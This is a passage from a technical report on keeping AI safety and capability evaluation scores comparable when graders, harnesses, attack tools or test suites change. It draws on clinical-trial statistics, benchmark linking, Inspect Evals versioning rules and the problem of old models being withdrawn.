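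The evaluator has to re-grade the failures as well as the successes, because a more sensitive grader will find successes that the old one missed. Re-grading only the transcripts that the old grader marked as successes can never raise the rate. If attackers stopped as soon as the old grader recorded a success, and the new grader rejects that success, nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on a later try. Counting the goal as a failure makes the reference model look safer than it is, so an equally safe new model may cause a false alarm.

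Software errors can also make re-graded scores wrong. For tasks where an agent changes files or databases, the grader may have to replay the agent's actions to reconstruct the final state. When Liu re-graded four old files of telephone-support runs, the program failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual calls but still produced a final score.

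Some runs may never have reached the grader. On another leaderboard, Liu found that a general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading. The program graded only 51% of the agent's runs and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs, the agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with a specialised agent. In a jailbreak test, a similar fault would record ungraded attacks as unsuccessful and make a model look safer than it is.

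Liu therefore recommends that leaderboards report the share of runs that were graded, name the grader version used for each score, and publish a list of what changed after each re-grade. Before a re-grade, an evaluator can also run the old grader, if it still exists, on a few transcripts to check that it reproduces the original scores.

### Correcting for measured grader error

Re-grading makes the grader the same for every model, but it doesn't make the grader equally accurate on every model. For that, people have to label a sample of the outputs so that the evaluator can estimate the TPR and FPR. Solving the earlier formula for α then gives the true success rate:

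α = (graded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the earlier example, the old grader's rate for the bridge model was 14%, so the corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.9 − 0.10), or 5%. Correcting the new grader's 6.4% also gives 5%, so the two graders now agree.

The correction needs many human labels when attacks rarely succeed. If the evaluator estimates the old grader's FPR from 100 failed attacks, the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. This gives the corrected rate of 5% a standard error of about 3.6 points, before counting any uncertainty in the TPR or the graded rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for computing confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates.

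Measuring a grader's error rates on one model and using them for all models saves money, but it can make comparisons badly wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from one grader put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded the true difference.

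The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a TPR minus FPR of only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the FPR. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference between the models was close to zero, but the interval ran from about −64 to +53 points. Another method started from the human labels for each model and used the grader only to make the estimate more precise. It got the direction right but put Gemma 15 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting the TPR and FPR for each model, and making weaker claims when these rates differ a lot between models or when the grader is poor.

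To compare results across periods, the evaluator needs to label a sample of transcripts from the reference model and another from the new model. The reference model's sample can come from old transcripts, so this is possible even after the developer has withdrawn that model.

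## Statistical models that allow unequal drift

Re-grading old transcripts can correct for a new grader, but not for a new harness or better attackers. The step-function adjustment for those changes assumes that the reference and bridge models drift equally, but results from METR, OpenAI and the jailbreak tests show that they often don't. An obvious alternative is a regression that doesn't make this assumption.

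### Letting the bridge drift on its own

Bofill Roig and colleagues tried this in their 2022 simulations. They added an *interaction* term, which applies only to the bridge's runs in period 2:

g(E(Y)) = η₀ + θ₁·B + θ₂·N + ν·P + η·B·P

The reference and new models still share the drift ν, but the bridge drifts by ν + η. This regression kept the false-positive rate at the intended 2.5% no matter how much the bridge's drift differed from theirs, but it had no more power than a comparison that used only concurrent controls.

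The step-function regression can borrow from the old results only because the older models' results include one more average than it needs to fit its coefficients. The interaction term adds a coefficient, and fitting it takes that extra average. The bridge's new average then determines only η, so the estimate of θ₂ is y₂₂ − y₀₂ and the old results no longer affect it.

In the earlier example, the reference model's attack success rate rises from 40% to 50% and the bridge's from 20% to 22%. The interaction regression gives ν = 10 points and η = −8, and a correct baseline of 50%, which is just the reference model's new score. If the developer has withdrawn the reference model, the data determine only the sum ν + η = 2, so ν could be 2 with η at 0, 10 with η at −8, or 30 with η at −28. All three fit the data perfectly, but they give baselines of 42%, 50% and 70%.

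A more complex regression cannot remove the bias from unequal drift, because any method that gives the corrected old score a weight w has a bias of w times the drift gap. If the gap could be any size, only w = 0 keeps the false-positive rate correct in every case.

A method can also borrow less from old results when they disagree with new ones. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues tested one such method, the meta-analytic-predictive prior, in *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024). This method uses old results from the control group but not from the other treatments. When old and new controls differed a lot, it stopped borrowing, which limited the damage. Moderate drift still raised the false-positive rate. They note that with methods of this kind, strict control of false positives rules out any gain in power. An evaluator has to assume something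 about the drift to gain anything from old results.

### Smoothing drift over time

A model can assume that drift is gradual. *The Bayesian Time Machine* (Saville, Berry and colleagues, 2022) divides a trial into equal time intervals and estimates a drift for each, assuming that drift continues roughly in a straight line. If αₜ is the drift t intervals back from the present, its expected value before seeing the data is 2αₜ₋₁ − αₜ₋₂, which lies on the line through the drifts of the two intervals that follow it in time. The model estimates from the data how far the drift can deviate from that line.

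*The Bayesian Time Machine* (Saville, 2023), a set of slides on the method, reports simulations with five treatments and ten intervals of 100 patients. The method improved power and mean squared error by about 20% compared with using only concurrent controls. Pooling did better than the method when there was no drift, or when drift rose and then fell, so the statement in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) that the method had a smaller error than pooling is only partly right.

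None of the simulated drifts was a sudden jump, and the method still needs equal drift, meaning each treatment's effect must stay constant over time. *time trends in clinical trials related to 2023 asa biopharm panel* (2023), a blog post from Saville's own firm, Berry Consultants, accepts that the correction doesn't work when treatment effects change over time, and doubts that any trial design copes well with that. This limitation matters less to AI evaluators, who mostly need a comparison under today's conditions.

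Smoothing doesn't always help in practice either. In PRINCIPLE, a trial of Covid-19 treatments outside hospital, researchers used the method to assess the drug budesonide. According to Saville, the drift was too uncertain for the old controls to add anything.

Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*, tested several other ways to model time. They simulated 10,000 trials for each scenario, with 250 patients per treatment and a one-sided test at the 2.5% significance level. One method fits a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. When treatments ran one after another with no overlap, and so no bridge, the spline had about 3 percentage points more power than the step-function regression.

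The spline does not need a bridge because it assumes that the control group's results are close just before and just after a new treatment joins. The false-positive rate stayed at 2.5% when the drift was smooth but rose when the drift jumped.

Dividing the calendar into equal intervals had a similar weakness. In simulated trials of about 1,500 patients with moderate gradual drift, each interval could cover about a quarter of the trial without raising false positives. When the drift came in sudden jumps, each interval had to contain fewer than 50 patients, because an interval that includes a jump pools results from before and after it. Krotka and colleagues conclude that the plain step-function regression, which starts a new period whenever a treatment joins or leaves, is the safest choice when conditions may change suddenly, provided that all groups drift equally.

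### Why this favors the plain step function

Changes to the harness and suite are sudden, because a run uses either the old software or the new, and a task is either in the suite or not. Human attackers improve gradually, but switching to a retrained version of an attack tool such as Gray Swan's Shade is also a sudden change.

The 2024 simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues show how sudden jumps affect a smoothing method, the Time Machine. They varied the size of the change expected between neighbouring intervals. With an expected change of about 0.01 standard deviations, the method gained power, but strong upward jumps raised the false-positive rate. For attack success rates near 50%, 0.01 standard deviations is half a percentage point, so a harness that adds 10 points causes twenty times the expected change. With an expected change of a whole standard deviation, the false-positive rate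 generally stayed near 2.5%, but power was about the same as the step function's.

It is therefore sensible to start a new period on the day the harness changes. Smoothing can still help track attackers as they learn within a period, but the estimate of drift across the change has to come from the bridge.

Krotka and colleagues also tried their methods on data from a real trial in progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease. They compared patients' scores from before treatment, when the true difference between the groups was zero, and left out some patients to imitate a treatment that joined the trial late. The step-function regression estimated a difference of −0.01, compared with −0.41 for concurrent controls and −1.70 for pooling. The standard errors were about 2, so this ranking could easily be luck. The gain in precision was modest, with a standard error of 1.90 instead of 2.03.

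### Showing the two answers separately

Marschner and Schou (2022), in *Analysis of adaptive platform trials using a network approach*, treat each period as a separate small trial and combine the periods by network meta-analysis, a method for comparing treatments through others that they have in common. For a new model, this gives two estimates of the gap to the reference model:

- Direct: y₂₂ − y₀₂
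- Indirect: (y₂₂ − y₁₂) + (y₁₁ − y₀₁)

The direct estimate uses only period 2. The indirect estimate adds the new model's lead over the bridge in period 2 to the bridge's lead over the reference model in period 1. If all single runs have the same variance, weighting the indirect estimate by ϱ and the direct one by 1 − ϱ gives exactly the step-function estimate. The two methods were also essentially equivalent in Marschner and Schou's simulations.

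Keeping the two estimates separate makes unequal drift easier to see. If the new model scores 50% in the example above, the direct estimate is 0 points and the indirect estimate is 8 points. A report that gives only the combined estimate, 2 points at ϱ = 0.25, hides the disagreement.

In the prostate cancer trial STAMPEDE, direct and indirect comparisons of the drugs abiraterone and docetaxel gave opposite results. Among patients randomised at the same time, the death rate was 16% higher with abiraterone than with docetaxel, although the difference could have been due to chance. Each drug had also been compared with standard treatment, and the published ratios of death rates were 0.63 for abiraterone and 0.78 for docetaxel. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a rough indirect estimate of 0.81, or a 19% lower death rate with abiraterone. In Marschner and Schou's more careful analysis,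 the test for disagreement between the direct and indirect estimates had a p-value of 0.017.

They recommend using concurrent controls for the main analysis and limiting old controls to a secondary one. They also want trials to publish results for each treatment in each period. AI evaluators could do this in one small table, which would let readers calculate both estimates themselves.

### Treating each model's drift as random

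Krotka and colleagues also tested a compromise between the step function and the interaction model. Each period has a shared drift, but each bridge can deviate from it by a random amount that averages zero. The regression estimates the typical size of these deviations and borrows less when they are large.

The effect on the borrowing weight is easy to calculate. Suppose drift varies from model to model with standard deviation τ. The gap between the reference model's drift and one bridge's drift then has variance 2τ², which adds to the uncertainty of the corrected old score. The best weight becomes:

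ϱ = (1/n₀₂) / (1/n₀₁ + 1/n₀₂ + 1/n₁₁ + 1/n₁₂ + 2τ²/σ²)

For attack success rates near 50%, σ is about 50 points. If τ is 5 points and each older model has 500 attempts in each period, ϱ falls from 0.25 to about 0.07. With 5,000 attempts, it falls to about 0.01. Borrowing should decrease as evaluations grow, because old results do the most harm in large evaluations.

Some bias remains. With 500 attempts and a drift gap of 8 points, the bias falls from 2 points to about 0.6, and the false-alarm rate falls from about 10% to about 4%, still above the intended 2.5%.

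Simulations by Krotka and colleagues support this. They compared the third of four treatments with a control group. Neither drifted, but at least one other treatment did, by up to half a standard deviation over the trial in most scenarios and up to one and a half in the most uneven one. The model with random deviations produced fewer false positives than the plain step function, but its rate stayed above 2.5%. When all groups drifted equally, the two methods had similar power. The unequal drift was always linear, so the results don't show how well the method handles a sudden change of harness.

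The improvement was largest when the other treatments drifted by very different amounts. This is expected because the regression estimates unequal drift mainly from disagreement among the bridges. If all the bridges drift by the same wrong amount, their results agree and appear correct.

In their 2024 simulations, Bofill Roig and colleagues found that bridges with widely varying drifts can be fairly harmless. They tested the last of ten treatments and drew the drifts of the other nine at random around the control group's drift. The differences largely averaged out, and the false-positive rate stayed near 2.5% even with the plain step function. AI evaluators can't count on this averaging, because the available bridges are often older or more robust than the reference model and may all drift too little or all drift too much.

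### The uncertainty that more runs cannot remove

If nobody can re-run the reference model, unequal drift sets a limit on how accurate the baseline can be. Suppose the reference model's drift is μ + δ₀ and the drift of bridge i is μ + δᵢ, where μ is the average drift and the δ's are independent with standard deviation τ. With m bridges and unlimited runs, the evaluator knows the bridges' average drift exactly. The error in the corrected baseline is then the average of the bridges' δ's minus δ₀. The average has variance τ²/m and δ₀ has variance τ², so the standard deviation of the error is:

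τ × √(1 + 1/m)

More runs can't reduce this, and more bridges can reduce it no further than τ. In METR's harness comparison, the log changes in time horizon had a standard deviation of about 0.27. The table uses that figure for τ, although some of that variation was noise between runs. The last two columns show the factor by which the baseline could be wrong in either direction at 95% confidence, assuming normally distributed drifts.

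| Bridges | Error in logs | Factor if τ is known | Factor if τ is estimated from the bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.1 | no estimate possible |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.9 | 67 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 0.27 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With four bridges, a model with a corrected time horizon of 100 minutes could have a true horizon anywhere from about 55 to 181 minutes. That is a factor of 1.8 in either direction, or nearly four months of progress at METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days.

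A single bridge gives one measurement of drift, so it can't show how much drift varies between models (τ). The evaluator then has to estimate τ from earlier changes of harness or suite, which may have been milder or more severe than the current one. Even METR's five models give only an imprecise estimate. If their log changes follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 0.16 to 0.78.

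A moderate number of new runs of the reference model can match the precision of unlimited runs on the bridge models. If the standard deviation of drift across models (τ) is 5 percentage points and there are four bridge models, the standard error can't fall below about 5.6 points, however many times they are run. About 80 independent attempts on the reference model would give the same precision at a success rate near 50%, without any assumption about drift.

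### Linking two suites through unchanged items

The limit depends on τ, so an evaluator can lower the limit by explaining why some models drift more than others. Exam boards have a similar problem when this year's test differs from last year's. They keep some questions in both versions and use them to put the two sets of scores on one scale. AI evaluators can do the same with unchanged tasks or with models run on both tests.

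Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with whole benchmarks. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 by definition. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with one equation:

log(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D)

Here s is a model's score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. Each model has one C, and each benchmark has one D and one α that apply to all models.

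If an old and a new suite both follow this equation, a model's new log-odds are a straight-line function of its old log-odds:

new = (α₂/α₁) × old + α₂(D₁ − D₂)

If the two α's are equal, the slope is 1 and every model shifts by the same amount, which is the step-function adjustment in log-odds. If they differ, strong and weak models shift by different amounts, which can be predicted from the line. Two bridge models of different ability are enough to estimate the line, but at least a third is needed to check it.

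METR's change of suite and harness gives a small test of this idea, using log horizons instead of log-odds. Seven models have both old and new estimates. The standard deviation of their log changes was 0.45, but only 0.26 around a straight line fitted to their old horizons. When each model's new horizon was predicted from the other six, the line did clearly better than a common shift but barely better than no correction. Its predictions were off by a factor of about 1.35 on average, compared with 1.50 for a common shift and 1.39 for the uncorrected old horizons.

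*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies linking to changes in how a benchmark is run. It treats the benchmark as a new item if, among models scored both before and after the change, more than half have different scores and the median change is at least one percentage point. A safety evaluator could treat tests with the old and new versions of Shade as two items in the same way. But the paper keeps only items with at least 15 scored models, and few safety tests have that many. The rule would also miss a change that affects only a minority of models.

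### Do unchanged items behave alike?

Linking assumes that one capability number explains how a model does on every item. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. Claude models did better than their equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Some of their data also came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, so the benchmark scores already included some harness effects.

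*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) provides a stricter test by comparing models on individual questions. Cacioli gave two pairs of small models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. If capability were a single number, a better model should be at least as likely as its predecessor to answer each question correctly.

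Results got worse on many questions while improving on others. Cacioli excluded questions that both models in a pair always got right or always got wrong. Among the rest, Llama improved on 34% and got worse on 28%, while Qwen improved on 47% and got worse on 39%. (The Llama percentages imply 591 changed questions, but another passage gives 426, which would mean about 23% improved and 22% got worse.) The changes in the two families were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11.

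This is less damaging than it sounds because more than 70% of questions in the whole set showed no reliable change for either pair. Some of the movement was regression to the mean, and chance could explain the number of questions on which Qwen got worse. Cacioli compared versions of a model, not versions of a test, and all four models had only about 8 billion parameters.

The differences between subjects are harder to dismiss. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite. If two suites had shared only their physics questions, linking the suites through those questions would have ranked Llama 3.1 below Llama 3, although Llama 3.1 did better overall. Averaging over more physics questions would not correct this error. The unchanged items need to cover the same mix of subjects as the whole suite or, in a safety test, the same mix of harms and attack methods.

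They also need repeated runs. For the Llama pair, a single run per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90. An evaluator who expects to lose access to a model should therefore run each item several times while it is still available.

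## Re-running old models: the version rules of Inspect Evals

Re-running the reference model avoids assumptions about drift, but an evaluator has to know when it is necessary. Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's open collection of more than 200 tests, gives each test a version label that changes when new scores may no longer be comparable with old ones.

### A number and a letter

A version label such as 3-A combines a number and a letter. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* requires developers to raise the number whenever a change could give the same model a different score. Such changes include new tasks, new prompts, new scoring rules and bug fixes that affect results. The letter advances when a change affects how people start the test, such as renaming an option from "max_toks" to "max_tokens". Scores from 3-A and 3-B are therefore comparable, but scores from 3-A and 4-A may not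 be. Neither part ever goes back, so 1-C can become 2-C or 2-D but never 2-A.

The number matters more because a change in scoring is easy to miss. The test still runs as usual but gives a different result, whereas renaming an option stops the old command from working. For a step-function adjustment, each new number should start a new period.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, suggests a different scheme in its *Best Practice* (2026). The scheme has three numbers: one for major design changes, one for additions and adjustments, and one for bug fixes. But a bug fix can matter as much as a redesign. Under this scheme, METR's correction to its curve-fitting program would have changed only the last number. The Inspect Evals rule is better for comparisons because it sorts changes by their effect on scores.

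The version number doesn't show how large the effect is. It can rise for a test that hasn't changed, because related tests share a changelog and get new versions together. It also covers only the test itself, so it stays the same if the attackers improve or the developer updates the model.

### The MLE-bench example

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains the rules using MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on past machine-learning competitions. Version 3-A, from 19 February 2026, dropped a competition that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each competition to six minutes, which changed the version's number, and added options for processors and memory, which changed its letter.

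The example gives scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5 on both versions. Each score is the share of competitions in which the model produced a valid entry, regardless of the entry's quality. Inspect Evals describes the scores as illustrative, so they are not evidence about either model.

| Model | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

An evaluator who tested GPT-4o on version 3 and GPT-5 on version 4 would see an improvement of 4.6 points. The gap is 3.5 points if both models are tested on version 4, and 3.1 points if both are tested on version 3. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the software upgrade.

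All these gaps are too small to mean much, since the standard errors of the four scores range from 4.4 to 7 points. Inspect Evals suggests treating differences within about two standard errors as noise. This rule is too lenient if a reader uses the standard error of a single score, because the difference between two independent scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large. The rule would then give a false positive about 16% of the time. It works properly if the two models' results on the same competition have a correlation of about 0.5, because pairing then cancels the extra variance.

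### Old models forward, new models back

Inspect Evals offers two remedies. The evaluator can run GPT-4o on version 4 ("backfilling") or install the old software and run GPT-5 on version 3 ("freezing").

Backfilling measures the gap between the models under the new conditions, and freezing measures it under the old ones. The two gaps can differ even with unlimited data. For example, if GPT-5 makes better use of extra time than GPT-4o, its lead will be larger on version 4. Both comparisons are valid, but deployment decisions usually need the backfilled one, because the newer test is more likely to reflect current attacks and tools.

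Freezing is better for continuing a long series of results. One run of the new model on the old test makes it comparable with every older model tested on it, including models that no longer exist. Freezing is also cheaper at first. With ten older models in the series, backfilling takes ten re-runs each time the version number rises, while freezing takes one run for each new model. Inspect Evals warns that both methods can be expensive for large datasets and for tests of agents.

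A sensible compromise is to run the new model on both versions and re-run only the reference model on the new version. If the reference model already has a score on the old version, both models will then have scores on both versions, and the evaluator can see whether the gap between them depends on the version. The new model's scores can also be used to link the two versions in later comparisons.

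### When the old model is gone

Backfilling is impossible once the developer has withdrawn the old model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and the remaining GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027, so users will soon be unable to repeat Inspect Evals' example through OpenAI's standard service.

The same is true of METR's harness comparison from January 2026. The dates below come from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

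| Model in METR's comparison | Withdrawal date |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 |

About a year after METR published its results, none of the five models will be available through their developers' standard services. Some Claude models may remain available longer on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, which set their own retirement dates.

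Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models. OpenAI promises at least six months for most models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, although its own table shows only three months' notice for GPT-4o.

Developers could keep old models available to researchers, but they have made few firm promises to do so. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every public model for at least as long as the company exists. But outside evaluators can't test a model whose weights are only stored. Anthropic says the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. It still offers Claude Opus 3 on request, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't promise the same for other models. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated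 capacity after a model is shut down.

Research papers often rely on closed models that later become unavailable. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of those that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34% relied on at least one that had since been shut down. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that cited models were retired an average of 546 days after a paper's publication, counting only models with a known retirement date. But models can be retired much sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that finished its measurements on 11 June 2026, and ten of the fifteen models it used were gone by 17 August.

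### When the name stays but the model changes

Requests for a withdrawn model usually return an error, which alerts the evaluator, but Google sometimes redirects them to a newer model. Since 8 October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An evaluator who tried to re-run 3.7 Flash as the reference model for 3.8 Flash would now be comparing 3.8 Flash with itself, and would find no real difference even if the two versions differed in safety.

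This can happen soon after a model's release. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, and according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Google announced these changes, but other providers may change a model without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in services that ran open-weight models.

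An evaluator can avoid this by keeping a private copy of an open-weight model and running it on the same serving software. Epoch AI found that the same open model got different scores from different providers, partly because some cut its answers short.

Before re-running a closed model on the new test, the evaluator can re-run part of the old test under the old conditions. If the results differ from the stored ones by more than chance would explain, the model or the service has changed, and results on the new test would reflect both that change and the drift in test conditions. A small sample will catch a switch to a very different model but could easily miss a modest update.

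### When the old test no longer works

If a frozen suite is saturated, meaning that good models get nearly everything right, it can't show which of them is better. If its tasks have leaked onto the internet, the new model may have trained on them, while the old model, which came out earlier, had less chance to.

Suppose two models each refuse 80% of harmful requests they haven't trained on, but the new one has trained on a quarter of the test and refuses every request in that quarter. Its score is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80 = 85%, which overstates its safety by 5 points. In a test of dangerous abilities, training on the test would make the new model look more dangerous than it is.

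Old software may also not work with new models. Many harnesses set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words. Anthropic removed this setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its programming interface, and its recent models reject any value except the default even on earlier versions. A harness that sets the temperature to zero therefore needs changes before it can test a new Claude model, and this slightly alters the test conditions. Parts of a test can also become unavailable. Because one of MLE-bench's competitions is unavailable, nobody can now freeze the test at version 2 and run all of it.

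### How to divide new runs between reference and bridge

If the reference model is still available but the budget is small, spending the whole budget on new runs of that model is at least as precise as splitting it between that model and a bridge. This holds under equal drift, provided that runs of both models cost the same and have the same variance.

Suppose the evaluator can afford T new runs in period 2, with r on the reference model and b on the bridge, so r + b = T. Each run has variance σ². The reference model's new average has variance σ²/r. Its old average, corrected with the bridge, has variance σ²(k + 1/b), where

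k = 1/n₀₁ + 1/n₁₁

As before, n₀₁ and n₁₁ are the numbers of old runs of the reference and bridge models. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and the best weighted average of two independent estimates has a precision equal to the sum of theirs:

precision = (1/σ²) × [r + b/(1 + k·b)]

The square bracket is the number of new reference runs that would give the same precision. With unlimited old data, k is zero and the bracket is r + b = T, so the split between reference and bridge runs makes no difference. The old results then give the exact gap between the two models, and equal drift leaves it unchanged, so a new bridge run adjusted by that gap is as informative as a new reference run.

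With limited old data, k is above zero, so b/(1 + k·b) is smaller than b and the total is below T whenever the bridge gets any runs. The loss, k·b²/(1 + k·b), grows with b, so the best choice is b = 0. The table shows what 200 new runs are worth.

| New reference runs | New bridge runs | Worth, unlimited old data | Worth, 5,000 old runs each | Worth, 500 old runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
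| 150 | 50 | 200 | 199 | 192 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 196 | 171 |
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 185 | 111 |

With 500 old runs of each model and success rates near 50%, splitting the new runs evenly between reference and bridge runs raises the baseline's standard error from 3.5 points to 3.8. Using them all on the bridge raises it to 4.7. Dividing the bridge runs among several bridges doesn't help, because even with unlimited old data they give no more precision than the same number of reference runs.

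These figures make the split look better than it is because they assume both models drift equally. If the reference model's attack success rate drifts 8 points more than the bridge's, splitting the 200 runs evenly between them, with 500 old runs for each model, puts the baseline 3.3 points too low. Using all 200 runs on the reference model gives an unbiased baseline.

Bridge runs that already exist are still worth using. Suppose another project has paid for 500 new runs of the bridge model, and the evaluator has 150 new runs of the reference model and 500 old runs of each model. Adjusting the baseline with the bridge runs then makes it as precise as one built from 317 new reference runs, at no extra cost.

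The bridge is also useful when the reference model is no longer available, but its value is limited. However large b gets, b/(1 + k·b) stays below 1/k, which is 250 with 500 old runs of each model. More new bridge runs can't raise that limit, but more old runs of the reference model would have. The notice period before the model is withdrawn is the last chance to collect those runs.

A cheap bridge can change the answer. With unlimited old data, a bridge that costs half as much per run gives twice the precision for the same money, if drift is equal. If both models drift by the same number of percentage points, each run of a bridge with a 5% attack success rate would also be worth about five runs of a reference model at 50%, because its variance is about a fifth as large. But after the jailbreak examples, it is hard to believe that two such different models would drift equally.

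### What to record

A good record allows later comparisons even if nobody can re-run the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which requested comments on draft US guidance by 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices for reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge". Even basic details are often missing. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version.

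The International Network's guidance covers automated tests of capability and leaves out red teaming, but most of its advice on records applies to both. It recommends keeping full logs of the tested model and the grader, with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code. OpenAI adds the budget, including the number of attempts. For comparisons across periods, the minimum is:

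| Record | Later use |
|---|---|
| Dated model version, provider, run date, settings and safeguards | Checking whether a re-run tests the same system |
| Suite, harness and grader versions, with the code and grading prompts | Running a new model under the old conditions |
| Attempt limit, and whether attackers stopped after a success | Comparing models at the same limit |
| Result of every attempt on every item | Comparing models on unchanged items |
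| Full transcripts, including the grader's output | Re-grading old results |

Inspect does some of this automatically by storing the test's version label and the software package versions in its log files, but the evaluator still has to keep those files. In the study that lost ten of its fifteen models, the raw outputs survived, so researchers can still re-analyse them. Transcripts of successful jailbreaks may contain dangerous instructions, so evaluators may have to store them privately.

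Dong and colleagues also want researchers to plan for a model's retirement when they publish. They suggest releasing the model's outputs, naming an open-weight substitute with a reported baseline score, or stating that an exact repeat will be impossible. In a safety evaluation, the substitute would be a bridge model chosen in advance.
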